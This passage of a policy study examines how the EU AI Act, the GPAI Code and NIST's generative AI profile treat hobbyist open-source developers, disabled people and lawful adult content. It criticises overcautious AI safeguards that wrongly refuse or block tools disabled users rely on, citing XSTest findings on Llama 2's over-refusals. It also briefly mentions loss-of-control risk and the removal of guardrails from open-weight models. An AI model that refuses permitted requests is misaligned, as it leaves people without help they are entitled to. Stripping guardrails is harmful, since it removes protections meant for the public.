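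The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the compute figures support this for fine-tuning. Merging is less clear. Officials count the compute used to train the original models toward a merged model's total. If a hobbyist merged two models that had each taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would on a literal reading be 1.2 × 10²⁵, enough for the merged model to be presumed to pose systemic risk, although she had trained nothing. Whether she is the provider depends on whether the second model's training also counts as compute "used for the modification", which is debatable. Merging two models like the one in the earlier example would stay well under the limit, but the models that people run at home keep getting larger.

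### Who asked for these terms

Organised lobbying contributed to the exemptions. In July 2023, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION (a non-profit that publishes training datasets) released a joint paper. They wanted lawmakers to clarify that hobbyists and researchers who share open-source components are not engaged in commercial activity, and to scale the duties on large models to the models' size and use. The groups represented small developers more directly than proxies usually do, since two of the six, EleutherAI and LAION, had grown out of volunteer communities.

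More powerful groups also wanted lighter rules. That autumn the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding duties on makers of general-purpose models, and the French start-up Mistral, which publishes model weights, lobbied against them. The final deal in December 2023 included the exemptions. They match part of what the joint paper requested, but a government trying to protect Mistral would have sought something similar.

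The modifier test came later, through a consultation on the Commission's guidelines. The European Commission (2025) asked for replies by noon on 22 May 2025, about a month after it published the consultation paper. It particularly wanted to hear from companies that provide models or build on them, civil society, academics, other independent experts and public authorities. A volunteer could have replied as one of the "independent experts" if she thought of herself that way.

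LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) reported that the draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. By the estimate above, a one-billion-parameter model that a research group trained on two trillion tokens would have been just over the draft threshold but is well under the final one. The Act still covers many models. According to The Stack, the research organization Epoch AI had identified at least 201 above the final threshold and another 126 that might be.

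The Commission kept the one-third test for modifiers unchanged. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission added a clear statement that a modifier's duties cover only the modification. Both provisions help small developers, but companies of every size had reason to want them.

### Many letters and few people to follow up

Many small developers wrote to the American docket, but the community lacked people with time to stay involved after sending one letter. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told NTIA that open models drive innovation among "everyday developers, independent researchers, and small businesses". Its submission listed a head of public policy as the contact and included an annex on the economic impact of open models. An everyday developer working in the evenings could not have produced such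 a submission in five weeks.

Hugging Face (2024), the most active proxy for these developers in both Washington and Brussels, describes itself as a "community-oriented company". It sees which models people download and adapt, so it probably knows more about the community's work than any volunteer does. Its business depends on volunteers continuing to upload models, so it is a reliable ally against restrictions. It is a less obvious ally if volunteers want a platform to take more responsibility for what it hosts, or want to stop a company from using their work without payment.

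The European process was much harder to follow than the American one. The AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption, and the Code of Practice took another year from the call for participants to the final text. The consultation on the guidelines overlapped with the last months of work on the Code, so anyone following both had to read two sets of documents at once. PPC Land reported Meta's refusal to sign the Code, which was newsworthy because regulators needed Meta's cooperation. A volunteer developer's refusal would have gone unnoticed, and few volunteers publish models large enough for the Code's safety chapter to apply to them.

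Microsoft advised NTIA to engage directly with open-source communities to understand how a policy would affect them. For a scattered community this is more promising than waiting for letters, because officials could go to the forums where hobbyists already discuss their work. Someone there could have told the Commission how often people merge models and asked whose compute counts. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines in light of experience and says it will take views from the Advisory Forum and civil society. Open Future, which co-wrote the 2023 paper and now sits on the Forum, could ask the Commission whose compute counts.

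## Disabled people

Small open-source developers had few people to follow up their letters. Disabled people are better placed to follow up, because their organisations employ policy staff and many governments are required by treaty to consult them. But officials may still hear a lot about how AI harms disabled people and almost nothing about the AI that disabled people depend on.

Much of the harm AI does to disabled people comes from systems that other people use on them. An employer's software may score a video interview partly on facial expressions and mark down a candidate whose face moves unusually. A benefits office may let a program recommend who gets support. But disabled people also choose to use AI. Blind people have apps that describe photographs, deaf people follow meetings through automatic captions, people who cannot speak type sentences for a synthetic voice, and some dyslexic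 people check their work with a writing assistant. The same person might both use AI and be judged by it, such as a blind job applicant who uses an app to read an invitation to an interview that software will score.

In an interview about why the European Disability Forum (EDF) took up AI, the European AI & Society Fund describes a simulation in which a self-driving car failed to recognise a woman as a pedestrian and ran her over. The woman uses a wheelchair and habitually crosses the road backwards. Developers usually correct an inaccurate model by training it on more data, but after more training the car ran her over with even greater certainty. A tester who looked only at average accuracy might have recorded an improvement.

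Once somebody describes that accident, drafters can add it to a list of risks because it has a victim and a cause. They have no reason to list an image-describing app that works well. If a safety measure later makes the app worse, its users lose something they rely on, but a consultation about the harms AI causes has no obvious place to record that loss.

### What the European Disability Forum asked for

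The European Disability Forum (EDF) brings together disabled people's organisations from across Europe and says it advocates for 100 million people. Disabled people and their families run it, so it is closer to its community than most groups that speak for others, although a disabled person and a relative may want different things. Its report on AI, *Plug and Pray?* (Marzin, 2018), came out three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

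The European Disability Forum (EDF) responded to that proposal with long and specific demands in its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). The table compares the main ones with the Act as Kave Noori, EDF's AI policy officer, explains it in *A guide to monitor implementation in your country* (2025).

| What EDF asked for in 2021 | What the Act adopted in 2024 provides |
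|---|---|
| Accessibility requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk | Accessibility requirements for high-risk systems only |
| A ban on AI that determines access to education, jobs and most essential services | Such systems count as high-risk and need safeguards such as bias testing |
| A ban on emotion recognition, except for some research | A ban in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions; police and immigration authorities may still use it |
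| A ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces | A ban on live use by police, with three exceptions |
| Human rights assessments before anyone uses a high-risk system | Public bodies and some companies, such as banks and insurers, must carry them out |

The European Disability Forum (EDF) described, in general terms, the tools disabled people rely on. Its paper mentions computer vision for blind people, real-time captions for people who are hard of hearing and robots for people with limited mobility. It asked for public money to develop assistive technology, preferably in projects led by disabled people's organisations. EDF's *Ensure horizontal and mainstreamed accessibility requirements for all Artificial Intelligence (AI) systems* (2022), which eight digital-rights groups helped to draft, added predictive text and speech transcription.

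But EDF rarely warned that a restriction might take such tools away. It came closest with emotion recognition, software that infers feelings from a face or voice. In the body of the 2021 paper, EDF would have let individuals use it as an assistive technology, which some autistic people, for example, might want for reading other people's expressions. The formal demand at the end of the same passage left this out and allowed only research. A legislator who copied the demand might have banned a service that EDF meant to protect, at least where a company ran it.

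In April 2023 the board of the European Disability Forum (2023) resolved that assistive emotion recognition should meet the same privacy safeguards as research, including informed consent and the right to object. These safeguards would protect the people whose faces the device reads, but they would also make it very hard to use in public places such as a bus stop, where the user would need consent from strangers.

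EDF also wanted a complete ban on biometric categorisation, which the Commission's proposal defined as assigning people to categories such as sex, age or hair colour on the basis of biometric data. It was reasonably worried about software that claims to detect someone's politics or sexual orientation. However, an app that tells a blind user that the person in a photograph is a woman of about sixty with grey hair comes close to this definition. A lawyer could argue that the app processes an ordinary photograph and no biometric data, but EDF did not ask for an exception that would have settled the question. The final Act prohibits biometric categorisation only when it is used to infer sensitive characteristics, such as race and political opinions. By rejecting the complete ban, lawmakers probably protected blind people's access to such apps.

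### What entered the Act

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Noori sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that comes from one of the three listed causes.
3. It has a strong effect on the person's behaviour.
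4. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

One of the Commission's examples of banned exploitation is a therapeutic chatbot for people with intellectual disabilities that steers them towards expensive medical products. The ban applies even if the company did not intend the harm. Disability alone is not enough, since a wheelchair user is no easier to deceive than anybody else and would normally rely on the Act's general ban on manipulation. A badly designed or inaccessible interface does not count as exploitation either, so the ban does not help someone who simply cannot operate a product.

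The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained a version of this ban, so EDF cannot take the main credit for it. Accessibility is a better test of EDF's influence. The proposal mentioned it only as a voluntary commitment that makers of lower-risk systems could include in codes of conduct. Article 16(l) of the final Act requires high-risk systems to be accessible under two existing laws, the Web Accessibility Directive and the European Accessibility Act.

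*The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the European Disability Forum (EDF), attributes this provision to "our advocacy efforts". According to EDF's *How to advocate for disability-inclusive AI*, Noori shared the credit with EDRi and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law at an EDF webinar. They all had an interest in saying so, but the claim is fairly convincing. The proposal lacked the duty, EDF asked for it repeatedly, and in 2022 EDF recommended the reference to the European Accessibility Act that lawmakers eventually added. However, the drafters may partly have followed habit and legal advice, since EDF itself pointed out that EU laws often refer to the European Accessibility Act, and the EU had obligations under the UN disability convention.

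The evidence for disabled people's influence is still better than the evidence for sex workers' influence on the consent exception in the ban on intimate deepfakes, or for hobbyists' influence on the open-source exemptions. Those two groups also had no treaty to cite.

In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement on the European Parliament's vote on its position on 14 June 2023, the European Disability Forum complained that no political group had tabled amendments to extend binding accessibility requirements to all AI systems. In its later *AI Act agreement*, the Forum called the final deal a "partial win".

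The AI Omnibus of 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including accessibility, to December 2027, so disabled people are still waiting to benefit from them. The European Disability Forum's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* (2026) also objects to a change affecting equality bodies, the public authorities that handle discrimination. These bodies could previously request documents about a high-risk system directly from a company, but must now go through the market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. That authority must act without undue delay. EDF fears that it will treat discrimination like a product fault, because its staff know about products but seldom about equality law.

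### Tools below the threshold

Many of the AI tools that disabled people use are exempt from the accessibility duty. Noori lists personal assistants, text and speech generators, image describers and voice-controlled devices, which generally count as general-purpose or low-risk AI. Noori's toolkit also puts speech recognition in the minimal-risk category, alongside spam filters and video games. That is reasonable for most people, but someone who cannot use a keyboard may need speech recognition to write to a doctor.

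The Act ranks systems by how badly they could hurt people, and a tool's importance to its user does not raise its rank. EDF responds that an inaccessible product can itself be dangerous, as when a disabled passenger cannot operate a self-driving car's controls. It makes the same point about smart-home appliances, which most people would consider harmless.

Some of these tools must be accessible anyway under the two older laws. But accessibility law mainly concerns whether a person can operate a product, such as whether an app works with a screen reader. A chatbot can be accessible in this sense and still refuse to describe a photograph. Neither the summary of demands in EDF's 2021 paper nor EDF's 2023 resolution mentions such refusals. Few people had encountered one in 2021, and this may be what Mansbridge calls an uncrystallized interest.

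### What the AI Office heard about vulnerability

The AI Office's 2024 consultation on prohibited practices, which few ordinary citizens answered, asked about the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. CEPS reports that 176 respondents, about 46%, wanted the Commission to clarify the phrase about age, disability and socio-economic situation, while 166 asked about "significant harm" and 164 about "materially distorting behaviour". Many respondents are counted more than once because they could choose several options.

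Only 21% said they knew of a system that met every condition of the ban. Their examples included high-interest loans aimed at people in financial trouble, advertising that exploits users' mental health, social media that encourages compulsive use among children, and companionship apps. Apart from mental health, disability is largely missing from these examples, though the ban names it.

A separate question asked for systems whose status was unclear, and about 19% of respondents had one in mind. Respondents could use this question to warn that the ban might cover useful systems, and the financial sector did, asking for an exemption for systems that protect vulnerable clients. CEPS's summary of the answers includes no captioning tool, image describer or communication aid. The summary could have left out an assistive use that only one respondent raised, but no group seems to have pushed for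 assistive uses the way the financial sector did for its systems.

Disabled people do appear elsewhere in CEPS's study, as people at risk. Respondents said that a Danish welfare system had harmed disabled people and migrants, among others. On emotion recognition, they criticised HireVue, whose software analyses video interviews, for screening out disabled candidates because the software misread their expressions. Supporters of emotion recognition cited health and safety uses, such as detecting fatigue in drivers. An autistic employee who wanted help reading colleagues' faces in a meeting would have to argue that the reason was medical, and CEPS's account of the answers does not cover that case.

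### The US Access Board

The best American attempt to hear about both harms and benefits came from the US Access Board, which develops accessibility standards but does not write AI safety guidance. The Board is a small independent agency founded in 1973. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which also led to NTIA's open-weight inquiry, told it to consult the public and issue recommendations on the risks and benefits of AI for disabled people. Government Technology's *Federal Agency Outlines Recommendations for Accessible AI* describes these tasks.

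In May 2024 the U.S. Access Board (2024) signed an agreement with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) to involve disabled people in the work. The Board held an information session in July and three hearings in August. Two of the hearings, held on the same day, were for disabled people, and the third was for federal agencies and companies.

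The U.S. Access Board (2024) provided sign-language interpretation and live captions throughout. People could speak at a hearing, send an email or use the federal comments website, and the Board extended the deadline for written comments to 31 October. NIST's 2026 inquiry on AI agents relied on written comments through a website, with a contact for people who could not use it. People who find writing difficult had a much better chance of being heard by the Board than by NIST.

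The U.S. Access Board (2024) says its preliminary findings drew on the hearings, its own research and public comments. It presented them on 14 January 2025. CREATE's *Access Board's Preliminary Findings on AI and People with Disabilities* (2025), a summary on a University of Washington site, describes the aim as ensuring that disabled people are "both protected and empowered".

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January, six days after the presentation. On its AI page, the Board calls the January event the "closing session". Recordings of the hearings remain available, but the revocation removed the instruction that gave the findings a place in federal AI policy. AAPD has since turned to the states. In December 2025 it "strongly" condemned an order by President Trump to stop states from regulating AI (AAPD, 2025).

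Disabled people's part in the NTIA and NIST inquiries is much harder to trace. Imbue and Aaronson would both have counted AAPD as a non-profit, so their totals do not show whether it or any similar group wrote to NTIA. NIST's count of more than 240 organisations does not show whether any such group took part in its inquiry either. The Access Board's other partner, the Center for Democracy & Technology, did write about open models, but the passages NTIA quoted concern businesses and small models in general. The first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee included nobody from a disability organisation.

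### Safeguards that block the wrong people

Measures meant to protect the public can also shut disabled people out. Noori takes an example from a 2021 study by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Shomir Wilson of software that scores how positive or negative a text is. Moderators can use such scores to detect hate speech. The researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the description of the person:

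| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| My neighbour is a beautiful person | 0.85 |
| My neighbour is a tall person | 0.00 |
| My neighbour is a mentally handicapped person | −0.10 |
| My neighbour is a black person | −0.16 |
| My neighbour is a blind person | −0.50 |

A website that removes anything below −0.30 would delete the sentence about the blind neighbour and keep the one containing "handicapped", which many people find offensive. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because any setting strict enough to remove the sentence at −0.10 also removes those at −0.16 and −0.50. A blind person who writes about being blind would lose posts under a rule that was supposed to protect her. Five sentences cannot show how often this happens, and newer filters may well do better, but a developer could have found the fault in minutes by testing these sentences.

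Software that schools use to detect cheating causes a similar problem. Noori cites evidence that exam-monitoring software has flagged disabled students as cheats. He also describes an American university that supported the use of Grammarly, a writing assistant. After an update added a language model to Grammarly, the university's detection software marked a student's work as AI-generated, and the university punished the student. Noori does not say that this student was disabled, but dyslexic students are among those who gain most from such assistants. The AI Act treats software that monitors exams for cheating as high-risk, but a program that checks essays written at home may not count as high-risk.

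A developer might train a general-purpose model to refuse to discuss faces in photographs, so that nobody can use it to identify strangers. A blind user would then lose information that a sighted person gets at a glance, such as whether the people in a family picture are smiling. The developer could instead block identification and still allow descriptions of expressions. Similarly, a voice-cloning service might try to prevent fraud by requiring customers to record a spoken statement of consent before it copies their voice. Someone who has already lost their speech and wants a voice made from old recordings could not do this. Drafters who had heard from such a person could ask for another way to prove consent.

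### Where disabled people's interests conflict

The European Union of the Deaf's *Historic Moment* (2024) reports a general consensus in the disability movement that the AI Act was welcome but its safeguards were too weak. Conflicts are sharper over particular technologies, such as emotion recognition. Autism-Europe's *Towards Inclusive AI Governance* warns that it may misinterpret autistic people's communication. That is a good reason to keep it out of job interviews, but it doesn't settle whether an autistic person should be able to use it on other people.

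The Omnibus created another conflict by letting developers and deployers of AI at any risk level process sensitive personal data, including data about disability, without consent in order to find and correct bias. They may do this only if anonymised or synthetic data is not good enough, and they must not reuse or share the data. EDF objects that companies would largely judge for themselves whether they had met these limits. It warns that the result could be "turning inclusion into extraction", and is particularly concerned about recordings of sign language and atypical speech, which reveal a person's face, body or voice and have commercial value.

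Yet EDF's 2021 paper had called for disability representation in datasets, and people whose speech the software fails to recognize would benefit from better data. Suppose one speaker in 1,000 has a particular speech pattern. A test with 10,000 people would include about ten of them, and if seven refused consent, the remaining three would be too few to measure the software's error rate for them. Companies could instead recruit more people with that pattern and pay them. This would satisfy both EDF and the people who need the software, but it costs more than using recordings the company already has.

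The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities creates a similar tension. The Commission's guidelines describe the people it protects as having, in principle, more limited capacity to recognise or resist manipulation. That protection may be essential for some people with intellectual disabilities, but a cautious company might respond to the ban by keeping them away from a companion chatbot they enjoy. EDF has criticised guardianship laws that stop people with intellectual disabilities from refusing the use of their data, so it has reason to worry about companies making choices for them too.

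### The work of staying involved

After the Act passed, much of the work moved to the 27 member states. Noori's toolkit, first published in October 2024 and updated a year later, advises national disability organisations to contact the authorities that enforce the Act, collect testimony about systems that fail, and help people use their right to an explanation of high-risk decisions. The organisations will also be able to look up high-risk systems in a planned EU database, except those that police, migration and border authorities use, which will be in a confidential section. Noori expects most enforcement authorities to lack expertise in accessibility at first, and tells members to make sure they are paid when officials ask for their time.

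Few organisations can do all of this. Autism-Europe describes a multi-year plan by CERMI, Spain's well-established national umbrella body, to train its staff and list the AI systems it uses. EDF had to explain the Omnibus to its members eight months after it updated the toolkit. It says its AI advocacy is "only possible" because of grants from the European AI & Society Fund, which also pays for ESWA's digital work. The EU has helped fund some of EDF's publications, so official recognition has brought some money, but not enough for this work. EDF was also one of three disability organisations that signed the April letter about delays to the Advisory Forum.

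Someone who belongs to no organisation can still complain but has to find the right authority. National authorities deal with prohibited and high-risk systems, and the Commission deals with general-purpose AI. Noori's example of a general-purpose system is Be My AI, an app that describes images to blind people using OpenAI's GPT-4. If the app stopped describing people's faces, a user would need to know what kind of model it used before she could send her complaint to the Commission. She would then probably learn that the Act does not require anyone to restore the feature.

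## Where the main risk lists got their categories

Whether a company ever checks for a loss like the blind app user's depends largely on its risk taxonomy. Five prominent taxonomies show how harms get onto such lists. NIST wrote its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, and independent chairs wrote the list of systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. MIT researchers compiled the AI Risk Repository, and another academic team built AIR 2024 from government and company policies. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities, wrote the hazard list for its safety benchmark.

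### Lists built from other lists

Slattery and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, searched the literature and asked experts for existing classifications of AI risk. They found 43, extracted 777 risks from them, and sorted these into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The team has since added more sources and a subdomain for harms that arise when AI systems interact. On average, the original 43 classifications covered only 34% of the subdomains, so even specialists leave out most of what other specialists think important. The method also misses any harm that nobody had already included in a classification.

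Zeng and colleagues (2024) built the AIR 2024 list in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* by reading eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies, including the rules that AI developers set for their users. The list has 314 categories under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. It is long partly because they counted closely related acts separately.

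MLCommons wrote its list for a test. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (Vidgen et al., 2024) set out 13 hazards, with tests ready for seven. The full version, AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 hazards, after MLCommons dropped the one about elections. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts and count the answers that violate the rules for a hazard category, so the wording of each category decides which answers count against a model.

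### How NIST's twelve risks changed

President Biden ordered NIST in October 2023 to write the generative AI profile. The final version, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the general framework it supplements. NIST credits eight staff members and guest researchers, public comments, and an online working group. The group had more than 2,500 members, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*.

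The group was large enough to describe many uses of AI, but it had a narrow agenda: governance, tracing where content comes from, testing before release, and reporting incidents. NIST acknowledges that its suggested actions mostly address those four subjects.

NIST published a draft under the same title on 29 April 2024, took comments until 2 June and released the final profile on 26 July. Both versions have 12 risks, but their contents differ:

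| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | Grouped with bias, under "toxicity" | Grouped with dangerous and violent content |
| AI systems that deceive people or pursue the wrong goals | Part of "Human-AI Configuration" | Gone from that category |
| Disability | Absent from the description of bias | Named twice in that description |
| Nudity | Companies should keep it out of training data | No such action |
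| Explicit content that is not abusive | Described as a possible source of harm | Sentence removed |
| Suggested actions | More than 400 | 212 |

NIST explained only part of this. It wrote that the profile covers risks with existing evidence and leaves out speculative ones that more advanced systems might bring, which is probably why it dropped deceptive AI. In the draft, NIST had also asked whether to sort the 12 risks into technical failures, misuse by people, and effects on society. The final profile includes a similar grouping in a footnote, which NIST credits partly to an international scientific report that the UK published.

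NIST published no explanation for its changes on sexual content. In the draft, it had told companies to keep "harmful or illegal content", including nudity, out of training data. A medical illustrator, a life-drawing teacher or a performer could have objected to that. But NIST also cut the number of actions by about half, so any one action had a fair chance of being dropped even if nobody complained.

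In the deleted sentence, NIST conceded that some explicit content is not obscene, abusive, degrading or non-consensual, but added that it could still create privacy, psychological and even physical risks. The deletion probably helped the adult sector on balance. It removed the draft's only acknowledgement that the sector's lawful work exists, but also a suggestion that the work was dangerous.

Coverage of disability increased more clearly. The draft reported that image generators under-represent women when users ask for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. The final version adds racial minorities and disabled people to the under-represented groups, and lists disability among the grounds on which biased models can harm people. Commenters may have asked for these changes, or the drafters may have found better research.

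According to the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction concerned the parent document, but three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover much the same subjects. The new wording on disability is in the bias category, so NIST could remove it if it read the instruction broadly.

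### How discrimination left the Code's mandatory list

The first draft of the EU's Code, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists them as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the last one as "illegal" discrimination, which is narrower because much unfair treatment is lawful.

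The drafters treated the list as provisional. The first draft suggested there might be other risks, for example to public health. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily final, since the chairs might not have reached them yet.

The third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the list of risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess to an optional list, which also included privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters' reason. They considered the optional risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

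They also relied on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which ties it to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, a risk is not systemic if an older, weaker model poses it just as much, however many people it affects.

CDT disputed both arguments. The Act's duties to protect fundamental rights mostly apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. If a company builds a powerful model into a low-risk app, almost none of those duties apply. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology firms, requires no assessment of fundamental rights at all. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case.

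On capabilities, CDT pointed out that the Act's recitals name harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks of these models. It also cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

The move mattered in practice because providers had to define an unacceptable level for every risk on the mandatory list. Under the third draft, outside assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified, so a provider that left out discrimination would face no check on that choice.

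The chairs kept their reading of the law in the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. In their accompanying statement, they say the core of the Act's definition is a risk's link to the most advanced capabilities, and they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". According to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research no longer has its own entry, but models that autonomously create or improve other models now count towards loss of control.

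CDT won a longer list of examples that providers who sign the Code must draw on when they look for other risks. The list now includes non-discrimination, privacy and the environment, which the third draft had left out. Discriminatory bias also appears among the model traits that can give rise to systemic risk. But any further risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can consider discrimination, conclude that older models discriminate too, and stop there.

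The drafters' stated reasons neither confirm nor rule out the campaigners' claim that lobbying shortened the list. CDT's point about low-risk apps is harder to answer, because many of the tools that disabled people use are such apps.

### What the lists do with the three communities

The table shows whether each list treats each community's use of AI as a hazard, treats it as something to protect, or does not address it.

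| List | Lawful adult content | Small open-source development | Disabled people's chosen tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 600-1 | Not named; the hazard is obscene, degrading or abusive imagery | Partly a hazard: companies should check open-source components and fine-tuned models | Not named, though bias against disabled people is a hazard and accessibility a recommended practice |
| GPAI Code | Not named; the hazard is child abuse material and non-consensual images | Partly a hazard: how a developer releases a model can be a source of risk; small firms may get simpler duties | Not named; discrimination is an example of a possible risk |
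| MIT AI Risk Repository | Hazard: pornography is an example of toxic content | No category of its own | Not named; unequal performance across groups is a hazard |
| AIR 2024 | Hazard: adult, erotic and paid sexual content | No category of its own | Not named; discrimination over disability is a hazard |
| MLCommons | Hazard, depending on context | No category of its own | Not named; hateful answers about disabled people are a hazard |

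None of the 15 answers is simply "something to protect". The closest are the Code's allowance for small firms and NIST's practices on accessibility. The allowance does little for hobbyists because it applies only to firms training some of the world's most advanced models. The chairs assumed that only five to 15 providers would ever fall under the safety chapter, although Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models had already passed the computing threshold.

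Open-source developers appear mainly as a source of risk to others. NIST wants companies to record incidents involving open-source software and to re-test models after fine-tuning. This advice is sensible, but it is written for companies that use the software, such as a bank using a volunteer's model. The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its guardrails. Hugging Face again spoke for these developers in December 2024, when it commented on the systemic risks in the Code's first draft.

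### Sexual content

The two official lists cover sexual content only when it is abusive, illegal or non-consensual, whereas the other three also include lawful material. The MIT repository groups pornography with profanity and inflammatory political speech as content that violates community norms. AIR 2024 puts erotic material and non-consensual nudity under the same heading, though erotic material, unlike non-consensual nudity, usually has no victim. MLCommons is more careful and classes sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which matters only in some settings.

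NIST's wording is looser than its category suggests. NIST tags 14 of its 212 recommended actions as concerning obscene, degrading or abusive content, and most of these cover illegal material or general policies. But one is for companies to consider "objectionable" output when they rank risks, and another is to filter "inappropriate" content. In American law, "obscene" has a narrow meaning that leaves out most commercial pornography. A compliance officer who isn't a lawyer may well read "obscene", "objectionable" and "inappropriate" as all meaning "sexual".

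Another of the 14 calls for companies to consult communities to identify unacceptable uses. Elsewhere, the profile recommends working with experts to decide which uses are acceptable, but it never suggests asking a community which of its uses deserve protection.

A category in a benchmark can soon become a filter. Meta built Llama Guard 3, a free program that screens chatbot prompts and answers, around the MLCommons hazard categories, one of which covers answers that contain erotica. A two-person company that runs a service for writers of erotic fiction would block its own product if it installed the filter with every category switched on. The company could switch that category off, but a general-purpose chatbot company has little reason to do so, and a novelist using that chatbot can't change the setting herself.

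### Losing a tool as a harm

No list has a category for lawful uses that a safeguard blocks. A few passages come close:

- NIST warns that experts may be needlessly averse to generative AI and so "deprive themselves or others" of its benefits.
- It reports that people who tell a chatbot about a mental health problem react badly to unhelpful answers.
- It advises companies to review contracts with suppliers so that nobody can cut off a critical AI service arbitrarily.
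- The European Commission's chapter includes freedom of expression and information among the interests that a model could put at risk.

Each of these covers cases where people can be worse off without AI. But in the first, the user chooses not to use the tool, and in the third, the remedy is a contract, which a business can negotiate but a blind customer cannot. Freedom of expression is the most promising for novelists and performers, but it is one of more than a dozen examples, and a provider would have to show that a refusal was specific to the most advanced capabilities.

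A footnote in the profile helps explain the gap. NIST observes that any harm presumes a baseline, so its examples of harm from unequal treatment involve people who end up worse off than if no AI system existed. This is a cautious choice, because such people have clearly been harmed. But by that standard, a blind woman who loses her image-describing app has only returned to the baseline. If she gave up a paid reader, she is worse off than the baseline, but a tester would have to know about the reader to see that.

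The MLCommons benchmark also leaves out unjustified refusals by design. It counts hazardous answers, so a chatbot that refused every request would have a perfect record. But unjustified refusals can be measured. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) used 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and found that Meta's Llama 2 refused many of them. The test was available well before NIST finished its profile, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why the profile has no category for unjustified refusals.

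### Competing explanations

If the lists took their categories from **criminal law**, they should name child abuse material and non-consensual images but leave out lawful pornography. The final versions of the official lists fit this pattern. NIST's draft does not, because it included nudity, and most of NIST's 12 risks, such as false answers and emotional dependence on a chatbot, have little to do with crime. Law may also explain part of AIR 2024, because Zeng and colleagues included Chinese regulations, which ban pornographic output. A category can therefore enter an international taxonomy because one country prohibits the content.

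Recent scandals explain the examples in the risk lists better than they explain the categories. Fake intimate images of Taylor Swift spread across social media in January 2024, and three months later NIST's draft cited the case, calling her only "a prominent entertainer". The final profile dropped the example but kept the category and its name. Both versions cite reports that several training datasets contained hundreds of child abuse images.

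NIST's preference for documented harms favours those that journalists and researchers have already investigated, but the agency applied it unevenly. CBRN weapons stayed first on the list, even though NIST cited studies from the time in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine. In that case, NIST seems to have given more weight to fear of a rare catastrophe than to actual incidents.

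**Copying from company policies** certainly happened in one case, because Zeng and colleagues used those policies as sources. It probably accounts for much of the difference between the official lists and the others on sexual content. A company may forbid erotica because advertisers, app stores or payment firms dislike it, and its usage policy doesn't have to separate those reasons from safety. When researchers compile such policies into a list of risks, a commercial preference can end up listed alongside weapons and fraud. The MIT repository inherits whatever earlier lists contained, and Meta's filter is an example of a company taking a category back from a shared list.

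The Code's four mandatory risks closely match the four that OpenAI tracked in its *Preparedness Framework* (2023): cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Prović notes that the Code's requirement for a safety framework mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up. But the drafters did not simply follow OpenAI. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and the Code still included manipulation three months later. The first draft also included discrimination, which was never on OpenAI's list. The drafters and OpenAI may both have been following the same research on dangerous capabilities, and the Act told the drafters to take international approaches into account.

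Risk lists exist to name harms, which explains why they leave out benefits such as image describers for blind people and a volunteer's Welsh model. It doesn't explain why they also leave out the harm of over-restriction, which NIST could have listed as easily as it listed needless aversion to AI. The baseline in the footnote is a better explanation, because with that baseline restriction goes unnoticed without anyone having decided to ignore it.

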